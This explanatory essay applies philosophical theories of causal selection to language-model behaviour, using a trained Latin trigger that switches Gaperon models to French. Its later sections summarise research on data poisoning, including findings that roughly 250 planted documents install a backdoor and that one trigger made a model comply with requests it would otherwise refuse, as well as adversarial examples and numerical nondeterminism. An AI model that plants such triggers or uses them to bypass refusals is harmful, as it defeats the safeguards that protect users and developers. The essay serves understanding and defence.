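For the French trigger in the 8-billion-weight model, the index was 0.33, meaning that five of the ten heads were shared. The most prominent shared heads are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. Kulumba and colleagues searched individual heads only in the early layers where the model combines the trigger's words, so the two studies describe different parts of the same path. The studies are not fully independent, because several researchers worked on both and all the models belong to one family.

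The overlap suggests that the trigger uses heads the model already had for choosing its output language. Those heads would then be no more specific to the trigger than the last position is, although their function is much narrower. Lasnier and colleagues tested this by removing the shared heads and measuring perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. For German, the removal raised the perplexity of the continuation whether the trigger or an ordinary German passage had prompted the German. The heads contribute to German in general, so disabling them to stop the trigger would also damage ordinary German.

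Removing the shared heads made almost no difference for French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which probably gave the models several routes to French. They also caution that heads identified by patching may be necessary without being sufficient. The evidence for these French heads suggests the reverse. Restoring a head moved the model towards French, and removing the shared heads did little harm, which is the pattern of an OR gate. The patching experiment alone would have made the French and German heads look equally important.

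## Is the cause the prompt or the training that made the model respond to it?

The Gaperon models switch to French at the Latin phrase because their developers trained them to. An otherwise identical model without that training would presumably treat the phrase as three odd words in an English question. When a Gaperon model answers in French, either the phrase or the training can reasonably be called the cause, though the phrase came a moment before the answer and the training may have ended a year earlier.

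### One cell out of four

In a thought experiment, two copies of a model get the same English question with and without the trigger phrase, but only one copy was trained on the phrase. In the ideal case, they answer as follows:

| | Phrase absent | Phrase present |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the trigger | English | English |
| Trained on the trigger | English | French |

Some effects can be divided between the phrase and the training because each adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. Suppose the phrase made answers 20 words longer with or without the training, and the training made them 30 words longer with or without the phrase. A triggered answer from the trained model would then be 50 words longer than an answer produced with neither: 20 from the phrase and 30 from the training.

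The language switch doesn't divide this way. If we start in the top left cell and add the phrase first, nothing changes, and adding the training then produces the whole switch. If we add the training first, it changes nothing, and the phrase then produces the whole switch. Each factor makes a difference of 1 when the other is already in place, so the two differences add up to twice the effect.

Averaging over the two orders gives the phrase and the training one half each, which game theorists call their Shapley values, but the shares are halves only because the list has two factors. If the electricity supply is added as a third necessary factor, each share drops to a third, although nothing about the phrase or the training has changed. Woodward concludes more generally in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that when causes are each necessary, the effect is due to all of them together, and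 it makes no sense to credit it to any one of them.

### What the answer is compared with

The question "Why is this answer in French?" is incomplete without saying what the French answer is being compared with. A user who got English yesterday and French today, after adding only the phrase, is comparing the two cells in the bottom row. The training is the same in both, so the phrase explains the difference. If a researcher sends one triggered prompt to both models and gets French from only one of them, the training explains the difference, because the two cells being compared, those in the right-hand column, share the same phrase.

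The cause is harder to identify when both factors change at once. Suppose a company replaces the untrained model with the trained one on the same day that a user first pastes in a text containing the phrase. The user deletes the phrase, gets English, and blames the phrase. A colleague sends the full prompt to the old model, gets English, and blames the update. Both experiments are sound, but each on its own seems to show a single cause. Only someone who has seen both results can tell that the switch required both changes.

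### Conditions without a ranking

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that nobody was entitled to pick out one condition as the cause. In a passage quoted in *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009), he held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions that together guarantee the effect. For the French answer, the set includes the phrase, the weights, the rest of the prompt, the decoding method and a working computer. This list is correct, and it explains why the search for each condition's share failed. But it does little to explain why the model answered in French, because nearly the same conditions produce every answer it gives, in French or English.

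In the 1960s, the philosopher J. L. Mackie called a factor an INUS condition if it is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a combination that is *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the effect. In the toy model's formula, $F = (T \text{ AND } R) \text{ OR } O$, the phrase ($T$) is an INUS condition for a French answer. The phrase is insufficient alone because it has no effect on an untrained model. It is a necessary part of the combination "phrase and training", which is sufficient for a French answer. That combination is unnecessary because a prompt written in French ($O$) would also produce one.

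For something to count as a cause in a particular case, Mackie also required the rest of the combination to be present. This requirement correctly rules out the phrase as a cause when an untrained model answers a French prompt that happens to contain it. But the previous paragraph's points about the combination still hold if the phrase and the training switch roles. Both are INUS conditions, so Mackie's definition identifies what kind of cause each one is but doesn't determine which to call the cause.

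Lewis was content to leave this question open, since he wanted a concept of causation that doesn't discriminate among causes. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, call this concept egalitarian and illustrate it with an email whose sending was caused equally by the sender's click and by the electricity reaching the laptop. An egalitarian would list both the phrase and the training as causes of the French answer, without singling out either. Defenders of the remaining positions all try to say more about how the two differ.

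### Setting off and setting up

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, separates triggering causes, which precede an effect and are regularly followed by it, from structuring causes, which make a triggering cause produce the effect it does. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

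In this scheme, the Latin phrase is the triggering cause of the French output, and training on the phrase is the structuring cause. The phrase explains why the French appeared when it did, and the training explains why that phrase leads to French at all. People who argue about which one is the cause are often answering these two different questions, and both answers can be correct.

Whether an event is a structuring or a triggering cause depends on the effect being explained, so a prompt can be a structuring cause and a step in training can be a triggering one. Suppose a developer begins an ordinary model's prompt with an instruction to answer in French whenever the user writes the three Latin words. This instruction sets up the response as training did for Gaperon. If the model follows the instruction, the same phrase triggers the same switch without any change to the weights. During training,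 each document triggers a small change in the weights.

### What is unusual and what varies

Most people blame a forest fire on the dropped cigarette rather than the oxygen, though the fire needed both. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who discussed this example, proposed that people's sense of what is normal influences which condition they call the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe developed this idea into a theory. When something abnormal happens, people imagine the more normal thing happening instead, and they call the abnormal event a cause if the outcome would then have been different. They rarely imagine a normal event being replaced by a strange one, so they tend not to call normal conditions causes.

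"Normal" here covers both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen. In one experiment that Hitchcock and Knobe describe, an administrative assistant and a professor each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist later has none left to write down a message. Professors and assistants both often took pens, but only assistants were allowed to. On a seven-point scale, people's average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant. Woodward reports a similar pattern in an experiment with animated balls, where blame could not be the explanation. When two balls both had to get past barriers to knock a third through a gate, viewers overwhelmingly chose the ball that was usually blocked as the cause.

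In everyday use of a Gaperon model, the phrase is rare and the trained weights are present in every run, so the theory predicts that people will name the phrase as the cause. The prediction would be less clear if an intruder had slipped the trigger into the training data, because the intruder would have broken a rule. The phrase would still be unusual, but the user who typed it would have done nothing wrong. Hitchcock and Knobe combine both kinds of normality into one judgement and give no formula for weighing them.

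Frequencies alone are easier to handle. Woodward discusses a measure of causal strength that Icard and colleagues proposed in 2017. It adds a cause's necessity, weighted by how often the cause is absent, to its sufficiency, weighted by how often it is present. In the four-cell table, removing the phrase always removes the French, so its necessity is 1. Adding it produces French only in trained models, so its sufficiency is the proportion of models that are trained. The phrase's strength is therefore

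$$\kappa(T) = [1 - P(T)] + P(T)\,P(R)$$

and the formula for the training has $T$ and $R$ the other way round. Suppose a service runs many models, of which 90% are trained on the trigger, and 10% of prompts contain the phrase. The phrase scores 0.99 and the training scores 0.19. If only 10% of the models are trained and 90% of prompts contain the phrase, as might happen in a laboratory that screens models for triggers, the scores change places. The network's response to the phrase is the same in both settings.

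Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, also looks at variation across a population, but to establish a fact about the causes rather than about the people judging them. He wanted to know why biologists call genes causes and treat the rest of the cell as background, even though it is just as necessary. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), part of his answer is the difference between actual and potential difference makers. In a typical cell, different RNA molecules are copied from different DNA sequences by the same enzyme. The DNA is therefore an actual difference maker, while the enzyme is a potential one because changing it would change the RNA.

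Whether the phrase or the training is an actual difference maker depends on the population. In a week's conversations with one trained model, the phrase varies from prompt to prompt and the training doesn't vary. In a set of models that all receive the same triggered prompt, only the training varies. On the service with 90% trained models and 10% triggered prompts, both vary. If we code French as 1 and English as 0, the phrase alone accounts for 89% of the variance in the answers, the training alone for 1%, and their combination for the remaining 10%. These percentages depend on how often the phrase and the training occur on the service, so they aren't the shares that the four-cell table couldn't provide. With 10% trained models and 90% triggered prompts, the training alone would account for 89% and the phrase alone for 1%.

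### Stability and specificity

Philosophers also compare causes by features of the causal relationship itself, such as stability, which is the extent to which the relationship persists when background conditions change. Woodward points out that a relationship can be stable no matter how rare the cause is. For example, a poison can be hard to obtain and still kill most people who swallow it.

The phrase's effect survives changes to the rest of the prompt and most changes to the order of its three words, but it disappears in a model that never trained on the phrase. The training's effect, if we mean the link it created between the phrase and French, doesn't depend on anyone typing the phrase, though further training could weaken it. Which effect is more stable therefore depends on which conditions change.

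A cause is specific to the extent that varying it gives fine control over the effect. *Causal selection in context* describes a maximally specific cause as one with several states, each of which leads to its own effect, or nearly so. DNA is specific in this sense because many different changes to its sequence produce correspondingly different RNA. According to Waters, this specificity distinguishes DNA from other parts of the cell that also vary.

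By this criterion, the phrase is a much less specific cause than the training. It only switches the model between French and English, and no change to its three words will produce Portuguese. If the training data had paired it with German, the phrase would have become a trigger for German, and the same should go for any other language the model can learn. The training controls which language the model switches to, while the phrase controls only when it switches. So for a single trained model, Waters's two tests pick out different causes. The phrase is what actually varies, but the training is the more specific cause of the output language.

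An ordinary request such as "Please answer in Portuguese" has both advantages. It varies between prompts, and replacing "Portuguese" with the name of another language changes the answer to match. Nothing in the Latin trigger phrase corresponds to French in this way, which may be partly why a trigger seems a stranger cause than a request of the same length.

### Whether the choice is only pragmatic

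Someone who accepts all of this might still object that whether we call the phrase or the training the cause depends on our practical interests, since the network's computation is the same either way. Lewis called the usual ways of choosing a cause "invidious discrimination", and many philosophers have agreed that they reflect the speaker's interests more than facts about the world.

Woodward accepts that interests affect which factor people call the cause, but denies that this makes the choice arbitrary. Experiments like those with the pens and the balls show regular patterns in how people select causes, and these patterns often serve a purpose, such as identifying the best place to intervene. If dry leaves are nearly always present and lit matches are rare, anyone who wants a fire should supply a match, and calling the match the cause conveys that advice. Once someone has fixed the goal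 or question, an answer is often objectively correct or incorrect. Woodward also argues that selecting a cause is only one of several kinds of causal judgement. Even if norms influence the selection, they don't affect the more basic claim that the effect depends on both factors.

Woodward uses a medical example to show how a goal can settle which cause to name. A patient's malnutrition leaves them open to many infections, and one of these kills them. A coroner will probably record the infection as the cause. Woodward thinks there is much to be said for naming the malnutrition, because preventing it protects against all the infections, and because another infection might well have killed the patient if this one had not.

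A developer who wants to stop the French answers is in a similar position. Filtering the phrase out of prompts in its original order would leave at least four other orders that work more than 96% of the time. Retraining the model not to respond would, if it worked, deal with all of them. The malnutrition case differs in one respect, because infections are common and a malnourished patient is likely to catch one, while hardly anyone types the three Latin words in any order. If this user had not typed the phrase, they would not have typed another version of it instead. The phrase is therefore still a good choice of cause when explaining this one answer, even if changing the training is the better way to fix the problem.

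*Causal selection in context* criticises the philosopher Lauren Ross, who divides causal selection into a practical part (the goal) and an objective part (which cause serves it). The paper argues that the two parts depend on each other, because scientists set their goals partly according to the causes that their existing methods can find. Something similar probably happens with language models. People who can only type prompts will tend to ask questions they can answer by changing prompts, and those with access to the training data will tend to ask about the data. That is a reason to be suspicious of a field in which everyone asks the same question. It doesn't make the answers wrong, since someone who compares two prompts on one model and identifies the phrase that changed its behaviour is right about that comparison, whatever led them to make it.

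### Two hundred and fifty documents

If the training is a cause, it can also be a small one. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how few documents can install a trigger. In the main experiment, the trigger made a model produce gibberish, which is easy to detect in a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions.

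The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training text per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing the trigger into each data set, and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

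The researchers measured how much perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, rose when they appended the trigger to a prompt. A rise above 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at all four model sizes, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the models didn't learn to respond to the trigger.

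A language switch behaved similarly. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights from the open Pythia family and continued its training with documents that linked a trigger to a change from English to German. They varied the proportion of these documents from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had seen the same number of these documents switched at similar rates. When the researchers then continued training on ordinary text only, the trigger slowly lost its effect, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the documents. They did not test whether triggers learned at this early stage survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

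### A count or a share

Those 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The intervention therefore shrinks by a factor of about 22 when measured as a share of the training text, even though the number of documents stays the same.

The results are evidence against treating the documents' share of the training text as the cause. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 100 of them make up about 0.0014% of the smallest model's standard training text. That is nearly nine times the share that 250 documents make up for the largest model, yet the 100 failed and the 250 succeeded.

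This comparison changes both the size of the model and the amount of text, and larger models may learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. Other parts of the study keep the model fixed. For each of the two smallest sizes, the researchers varied the amount of ordinary text by a factor of four. In a separate experiment, they further trained an existing 8-billion-weight model to plant a trigger that made it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the number of examples with the trigger again mattered most.

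A plausible reason is that ordinary documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them does little to counter the planted response. It must have some effect, because further training on them weakens the trigger. The number of planted examples isn't the only factor, since the model needed more of them when Souly and colleagues packed many into the same training batch. They suggest that the deciding factor is the number of successive weight updates that involve the trigger, but they leave this for others to test.

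The number of documents, 250, is not obviously small either. Together they contain about 420,000 tokens, roughly as much text as three or four novels. That is far more than a three-word phrase, though still a small fraction of the 260 billion tokens the largest model was trained on.

### What one document contributes

Since 250 documents can install a trigger, it is natural to ask how much each one contributes. The direct test is to train the model again without that document and compare the results. If $m$ is some measure of behaviour, $\theta_D$ stands for the weights after training on the data set $D$, and $\theta_{D \setminus i}$ for the weights after training without document $i$, then the document's leave-one-out effect is

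$$m(\theta_D) - m(\theta_{D \setminus i})$$

This is counterfactual dependence applied to training data. It is also very expensive, because every document requires another complete training run.

Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the same quantity without retraining. Training tries to minimise a total loss, which adds up the model's errors on all the examples. Let $\nabla \ell_i$ be the gradient of the loss on document $i$, which records how that loss changes as each weight changes. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which records how sharply the total curves around its minimum. Removing document $i$ then moves the weights by approximately

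$$\theta_{D \setminus i} - \theta_D \approx H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta_D)$$

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of $m$ gives the estimated change in behaviour. The estimate assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely quite true of a large network. $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so for a language model it is too large to compute in full, and researchers have to approximate it.

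An invented model with a single weight shows why the effect of one document is often close to zero. Let $w$ be the strength of the model's French response to the phrase, and suppose it answers in French when $w$ is above 0.5. Each of $n$ planted documents adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ to the loss, which favours a $w$ of 1. Everything else in training adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 150\, w^2$, which favours a $w$ of 0. The total is smallest at

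$$w = \frac{n}{n + 150}$$

With 100 documents, $w$ is 0.4 and the answer stays in English. With 250 documents, $w$ is 0.625 and the answer is in French. Removing one of the 250 lowers $w$ to 0.6241. The influence function predicts this change well. Dividing the gradient for one document, $0.625 - 1 = -0.375$, by $H = 250 + 150 = 400$ gives about −0.0009. The answer is still in French, so if $m$ is the language of the answer, the leave-one-out effect is exactly zero for each of the 250 documents.

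Yet removing all of them would bring back English. In this model, at least 100 must be removed. If there had been only 151 planted documents, each one would have been necessary, because with 150, $w$ is exactly 0.5 and the switch fails. Whether a document makes a difference therefore depends on how many others like it are in the data.

Adding up the individual estimates doesn't solve the problem. Removing 100 documents lowers $w$ to exactly 0.5, and the answer is in English. Adding up 100 estimates of about 0.0009 each predicts that $w$ falls only to 0.53 and the answer stays in French. The prediction is wrong because each remaining document matters more as others are removed, while the influence function is calculated with all 250 in place. By the same method, 134 documents would have to be removed to restore English.

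In a real network, a leave-one-out effect this small would also be hard to detect, because two training runs on identical data but from different starting points can differ by more than one document's contribution. Souly and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the number of planted documents by hundreds at a time. A developer who suspects that the training data contains a trigger can likewise remove every document that contains the suspicious phrase and retrain a smaller model on the rest, since testing the documents one at a time might show no effect for any of them.

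## How can a tiny difference have a large effect, and can a rounding error be a cause?

In the one-weight model, removing one of 250 planted documents left the answer in French, but removing one of 151 would have turned it back into English. The weight moves by less than 0.002 in both cases. Whether a small difference matters therefore depends on how close the weight already is to the value at which the answer switches language.

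Small differences can produce large effects in at least four ways. Many small changes can add up. Two possible outputs can be so nearly tied that almost any change decides between them. Training can build in a switch, as it did for the Latin phrase. And since each generated token becomes part of the input for the next one, a single different token can change the rest of a text. A change that breaks a tie and a change that operates a switch can look identical in one pair of runs, though they support very different causal claims.

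### Many small changes that add up

The best-known early cases involved image classifiers. Changing every pixel of a photograph too slightly for anyone to see could make a network give a wrong label with high confidence. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even the simplest linear model would be vulnerable, whereas many people had at first blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

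Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $\sum_i w_i \eta_i$. If no input value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from raising every value with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every value with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. Each value contributes $\epsilon |w_i|$, and the total is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of input values.

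A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ input values. Let the weights have size 0.01 and let each value change by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The score then changes by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

although each value contributes only about 0.00004. If the score is the difference between two labels' logits, a shift of 5.9 multiplies the odds between the labels by about 365.

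If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical size of what remains is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.015. Each value changes by as much as before, but the effect is 388 times smaller. The gap widens with the size of the input, because four times as many values make the aligned effect four times as large but only double the random one. The direction of the change, meaning which values go up and which go down, matters most.

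To find a damaging direction in a network with many layers, Goodfellow and colleagues computed how the network's error changes with each input value, then moved every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. On a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, this raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were visible, at a quarter of the range from blank to ink, but people could still read the digits. In another experiment, training on random changes gave little protection against these aligned ones. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, one trained on randomly perturbed digits misclassified 86.2%, and one trained on aligned perturbations misclassified 17.9%.

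Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly near a given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on networks made of many linear pieces joined at boundaries. The original image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the line between them passed through more non-linearity than a line in a random direction did. So the sum above shows how tiny changes can have a large effect, but it doesn't reliably predict what happens in a real network. Direction matters even without the linear assumption, and the test result is further evidence that adversarial directions are unusual.

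### Equal shifts, different answers

Direction matters for a language model's activations too. Rewording a question always changes the activations, but only sometimes changes the answer. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reworded each of 500 multiple-choice questions in six fixed ways, such as recasting a plain statement as "It was X that did Y". Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, but 193 of the 2,394 rewordings of those questions (8.1%) made it answer wrongly. Gemma 4 31B failed on 185 of 2,568 (7.2%).

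Larger internal shifts were more likely on average to produce a wrong answer, but their size left much unexplained. Hu and colleagues took 72 rewordings that Qwen answered wrongly and compared the activation at layer 54, at the last position of the prompt, with the activation for the original question. Adding half of the difference to the reworded run's activation restored the right answer in 51.4% of cases. Random changes of the same length restored it in 2.8% of trials, and random changes at right angles to the correction did so in 1.6%.

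That result is less surprising than it looks. The correction points towards a state already known to give the right answer, while a random direction among thousands of dimensions hardly points towards anything in particular, for the same reason that the coin tosses cancelled. In a second, more informative experiment, Hu and colleagues paired a failed rewording of a question with a successful one. They split the internal shift at layer 54 into a part that continued the shift from layer 52 and a "sideways" part at right angles to it. They then replaced the failed run's sideways direction with the successful run's, keeping the lengths of both parts the same. This repaired 33 of 44 failures (75%), compared with about 39% for equally large edits using random sideways directions. The reverse exchange broke 34% of the successful runs, compared with about 1% for random directions. Shifts of the same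 size therefore led to different answers depending on their direction. The 39% repaired by random directions suggests that removing the harmful direction was sometimes enough, whatever replaced it.

They also tested a single component, the output of the attention heads in layer 54, on questions they had not used before. Restoring its original value repaired 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random changes of matched size repaired none. The same edit had no clear benefit when averaged over all the rewordings, including the many that had done no harm.

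Some of the rewordings may have changed the questions, but that doesn't account for the failures. An AI system screened a sample of 600 rewordings and rejected all the examples from three of the six methods. Among the rewordings of Qwen's questions that passed, the failure rate was 8.6%, about the same as before.

### Nearly tied outputs

Hu and colleagues found that they could predict many failures without looking at the rewording. Ranking rewordings by how small the model's lead was on the original question (the logit of the right option minus that of its closest rival) placed failing rewordings above harmless ones about 87% of the time. The rewordings mostly overturned answers that were already close.

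The condition for a flip is simple at temperature zero, where the token with the highest logit always wins. Suppose token A leads token B by $\Delta = z_A - z_B$, and some disturbance adds $e_A$ to the first logit and $e_B$ to the second. B wins if

$$e_B - e_A > \Delta$$

A disturbance that raises the logits of A and B equally doesn't change which is higher, however large the disturbance is. One that favours B by 0.02 puts B ahead if A led by 0.01, but not if A led by 5.

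When the lead is that small, a synonym, an extra space or a different order of answer options may each be enough to reverse it, so the answer in any given run may depend on all of them. Hu and colleagues found something similar when they presented the options in four different orders. Among questions that the model answered correctly in every order before rewording, 32 rewordings caused a failure in at least one order. Of these, 28 caused a failure in only one order, and none in all four. Both the rewording and the order of the options were therefore causes of each failure.

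### A learned switch

The Latin phrase requires neither a near-tie nor thousands of coordinated changes. In an invented example, let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ be internal signals that each equal 1 when one of the phrase's three words is present and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the logits of French words rise by

$$6 \times \max(0,\; s_1 + s_2 + s_3 - 2)$$

The first two words add nothing, but the third adds 6. A common type of artificial neuron computes this kind of function, and training sets the numbers in it.

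Ordinary language depends on small differences in wording that have large effects. Changing "answer in French" to "answer in Finnish" alters a few letters of the prompt and nearly every word of the answer, as the user would expect.

In Gaperon the routes probably work in sequence. The phrase raises the logits of French words enough for the model to output one, and from then on the French already written also makes the model more likely to continue in French. In terms of the toy model, $O$ changes from 0 to 1 after the first few words.

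### One token and the rest of the text

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how much later text depends on individual tokens. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question, then replaced each token of the answer in turn with the other tokens the model was likely to have chosen. After each replacement, they had the model finish the text many times and compared the final answers. They called a token a forking token if replacing it led to a very different outcome.

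Some forks are unsurprising. If a model writes that the current year is 2021, it will name Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state, but if it writes 2024, it will name King Charles. Bigelow and colleagues also found forks at punctuation marks and at the choice between "that" and "who". In one answer to a trivia question, the correct name remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when almost all the probability suddenly moved to a wrong name.

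Which tokens act as forks depends on the task. In competition mathematics, *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found that the most common forks were variables, digits and operators such as the equals sign. In an example from *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), a small Llama model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and went on to leave the birthday host out of the calculation. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and reached the right answer. The paper presents this only as an illustration, which is appropriate because the weakened preference also affected every later token. Measuring the comma's own effect would require a run in which only the comma changes.

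In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) made that kind of change to the first token of the reasoning that three models write before they answer. Reasoning that begins with "Okay" or "Alright" is usually much longer than reasoning that begins with "To" or "First", and forcing a model to start with one of these words produces the same difference.

Changing the first word of a reasoning text can change the text's length even when the words right after it stay the same. Liu and colleagues took texts that had begun with a "long" word, replaced only that word, kept the next 199 tokens the same, and let the model continue. In the smallest model, the average length of the remaining text fell from 1,461 tokens to 419 with "To" and 525 with "First". Accuracy on the grade-school maths problems fell only from 88.6% to between 86% and 87%, so the model still solved most of them. The opposite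 replacement lengthened the text, though in one model only from 43 remaining tokens to 75.

Since the words in between were identical, the first token must also have affected the later text directly. Attention heads at any later position can attend to it. Most later predictions barely depended on the first token, and the most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for roughly 69–82% of the total difference. When Liu and colleagues blocked attention to the first token at the sensitive positions, the gap in length between texts beginning with "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51–96%. Blocking it at every third position had less effect, even though this covered more positions.

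Bigelow's method measures everything that follows from swapping a token, while Liu's holds some of the consequences fixed. Someone who says one word "decided" a text could mean either effect, and the two may differ in size.

### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round almost every result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, so adding 0.4 twice leaves the total at 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the type of graphics processor, how many processors are used and how many requests they handle together.

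For this reason, a language model at temperature zero is only approximately a fixed function of its prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy and length of the answers varied between combinations. Where two runs diverged, rounding had reversed the order of the two most likely tokens. A 32-bit format, which keeps more digits, made the results much more consistent.

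In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied how such errors grow or vanish inside the network. They added tiny amounts to the numbers that represent the prompt and recorded the final activation, from which the model computes its logits. The effect on this activation depended on the size of the addition.

- In the *constant* regime, the addition is so small that rounding wipes it out, and the final activation is identical to the last bit.
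- In the *chaotic* regime, the addition survives, but the rounding errors it sets off outweigh its own effect. The final activation jumps erratically, and the direction of the addition hardly matters.
- In the *signal-dominated* regime, the addition is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, and some directions have much more effect than others, as calculus predicts.

Instability here is the change in the final activation divided by the change in the input, for each small step along a line. The median was exactly zero for both models and both sets of prompts, while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. This can happen if most steps have no effect and a few cause jumps. Suppose that 99 out of 100 steps of size $10^{-10}$ have no effect and one changes the activation by 0.0001. The ratio for that step is a million, so the mean is 10,000 and the median is zero. The large means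 therefore come from dividing small jumps by much smaller steps. For three of the four combinations of model and prompt set, the largest total change in the activation was below 0.0004.

Islam and colleagues tested whether such jumps could alter an output. They took the prompt "The capital of France is" and shifted its internal representation until the two most likely next tokens were almost tied. They then tested a grid of points around that state, spaced $10^{-10}$ apart. The most likely token differed in about 16% of neighbouring pairs. That figure would have been well under 1% if a single straight line had separated the two tokens, and 50% if each point's token had been chosen independently at random from the two.

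The 16% applies only to a tie that the researchers built around one prompt. On the ordinary prompts, the top token's average lead was between 0.5 and 1.0 and barely moved during the tests, so the jumps will rarely have changed the output. The sample was also small, because the researchers tested only two models, one on 100 prompts from each set and the other on only 10. Islam and colleagues suggest that numerical chaos explains many failures of systems in which several language models work together, but they didn't test any such system.

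### The same prompt in two number formats

Rounding matters in practice only if ordinary prompts, not just specially constructed ones, bring a model close to a tie between tokens. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, always taking the most likely token. BF16 can represent a wider range of numbers but keeps fewer digits. Repeated runs in the same format were identical, but 49–100% of the answers differed somewhere between formats, depending on the model and the benchmark. For one model with 3 billion weights, switching formats changed whether the answer was right on 19% of grade-school maths problems.

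Suppose a user writes half a question in English and half in French, and the most likely English word to start the answer has a logit of 10.00 and the most likely French word has 9.99. Between 8 and 16, BF16 can only represent multiples of 0.0625, so both logits round to 10. The software then has to break the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, which might be the French one. FP16 has steps of about 0.008 in this range, so the two logits stay different and the answer begins in English.

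Exact ties of this kind do occur. Du and colleagues gave 100 maths problems to a model with 1.1 billion weights, and it produced different texts in the two formats for 59 of them. In 30 of those 59 cases, the top two tokens had exactly equal logits at the point of divergence. In matched cases where the texts agreed, the top token's median lead was about 5.9. The cases that diverged had smaller leads, but the rounding error that had built up over the model's 22 layers was no greater than in the matched cases.

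A whole answer often contains a near-tie, even though near-ties are rare at any one token. Du and colleagues found a lead below 0.001 at roughly 1% of steps. If such steps occurred independently, a 200-token answer would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. After a flip, the two runs diverge further because each continues from a different text.

A different text needn't mean a different result. On a set of programming problems, another comparison by Du and colleagues, the same 3-billion-weight model wrote identical code in both formats only 26% of the time, but the two versions agreed on whether they passed the tests 98% of the time. (The model solved only about half of the problems, so many of these pairs are two programs that both failed.)

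Du and colleagues also tested their explanation by intervention. When the lead fell below 0.001, they used a 32-bit format to recompute only the last step, which turns the final activation into logits. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points for the models where it helped. Extending the 32-bit computation to earlier layers reduced agreement. Recomputing the last step stopped helping when the processor handled eight or more requests at once, so errors from earlier layers evidently matter in that setting.

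### One weight at the start of training

Small differences can also grow during training, because it is a long computation in which each step starts from the result of the last. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separated this effect from the usual randomness of training. They made two copies of a network, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order with the same random choices. In a small image classifier, altering a single weight at the start was enough to turn the copies into different networks.

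To show that the networks really differed, Altıntaş and colleagues moved in a straight line from one set of trained weights to the other and measured how much the training loss rose on the way. A large rise means the two training runs settled in separate valleys of the loss. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other didn't remove the rise, which suggests the copies weren't the same network with its neurons in a different order.

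This sensitivity fades quickly, and the same alterations had much less effect when the researchers made them 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the network's initial scale still separated the copies. The direction of the change made little difference at the start of training but mattered more later, which resembles Islam's chaotic and signal-dominated regimes. The name "butterfly effect" is slightly imprecise, because the distance between the copies didn't grow exponentially as it would in textbook chaos.

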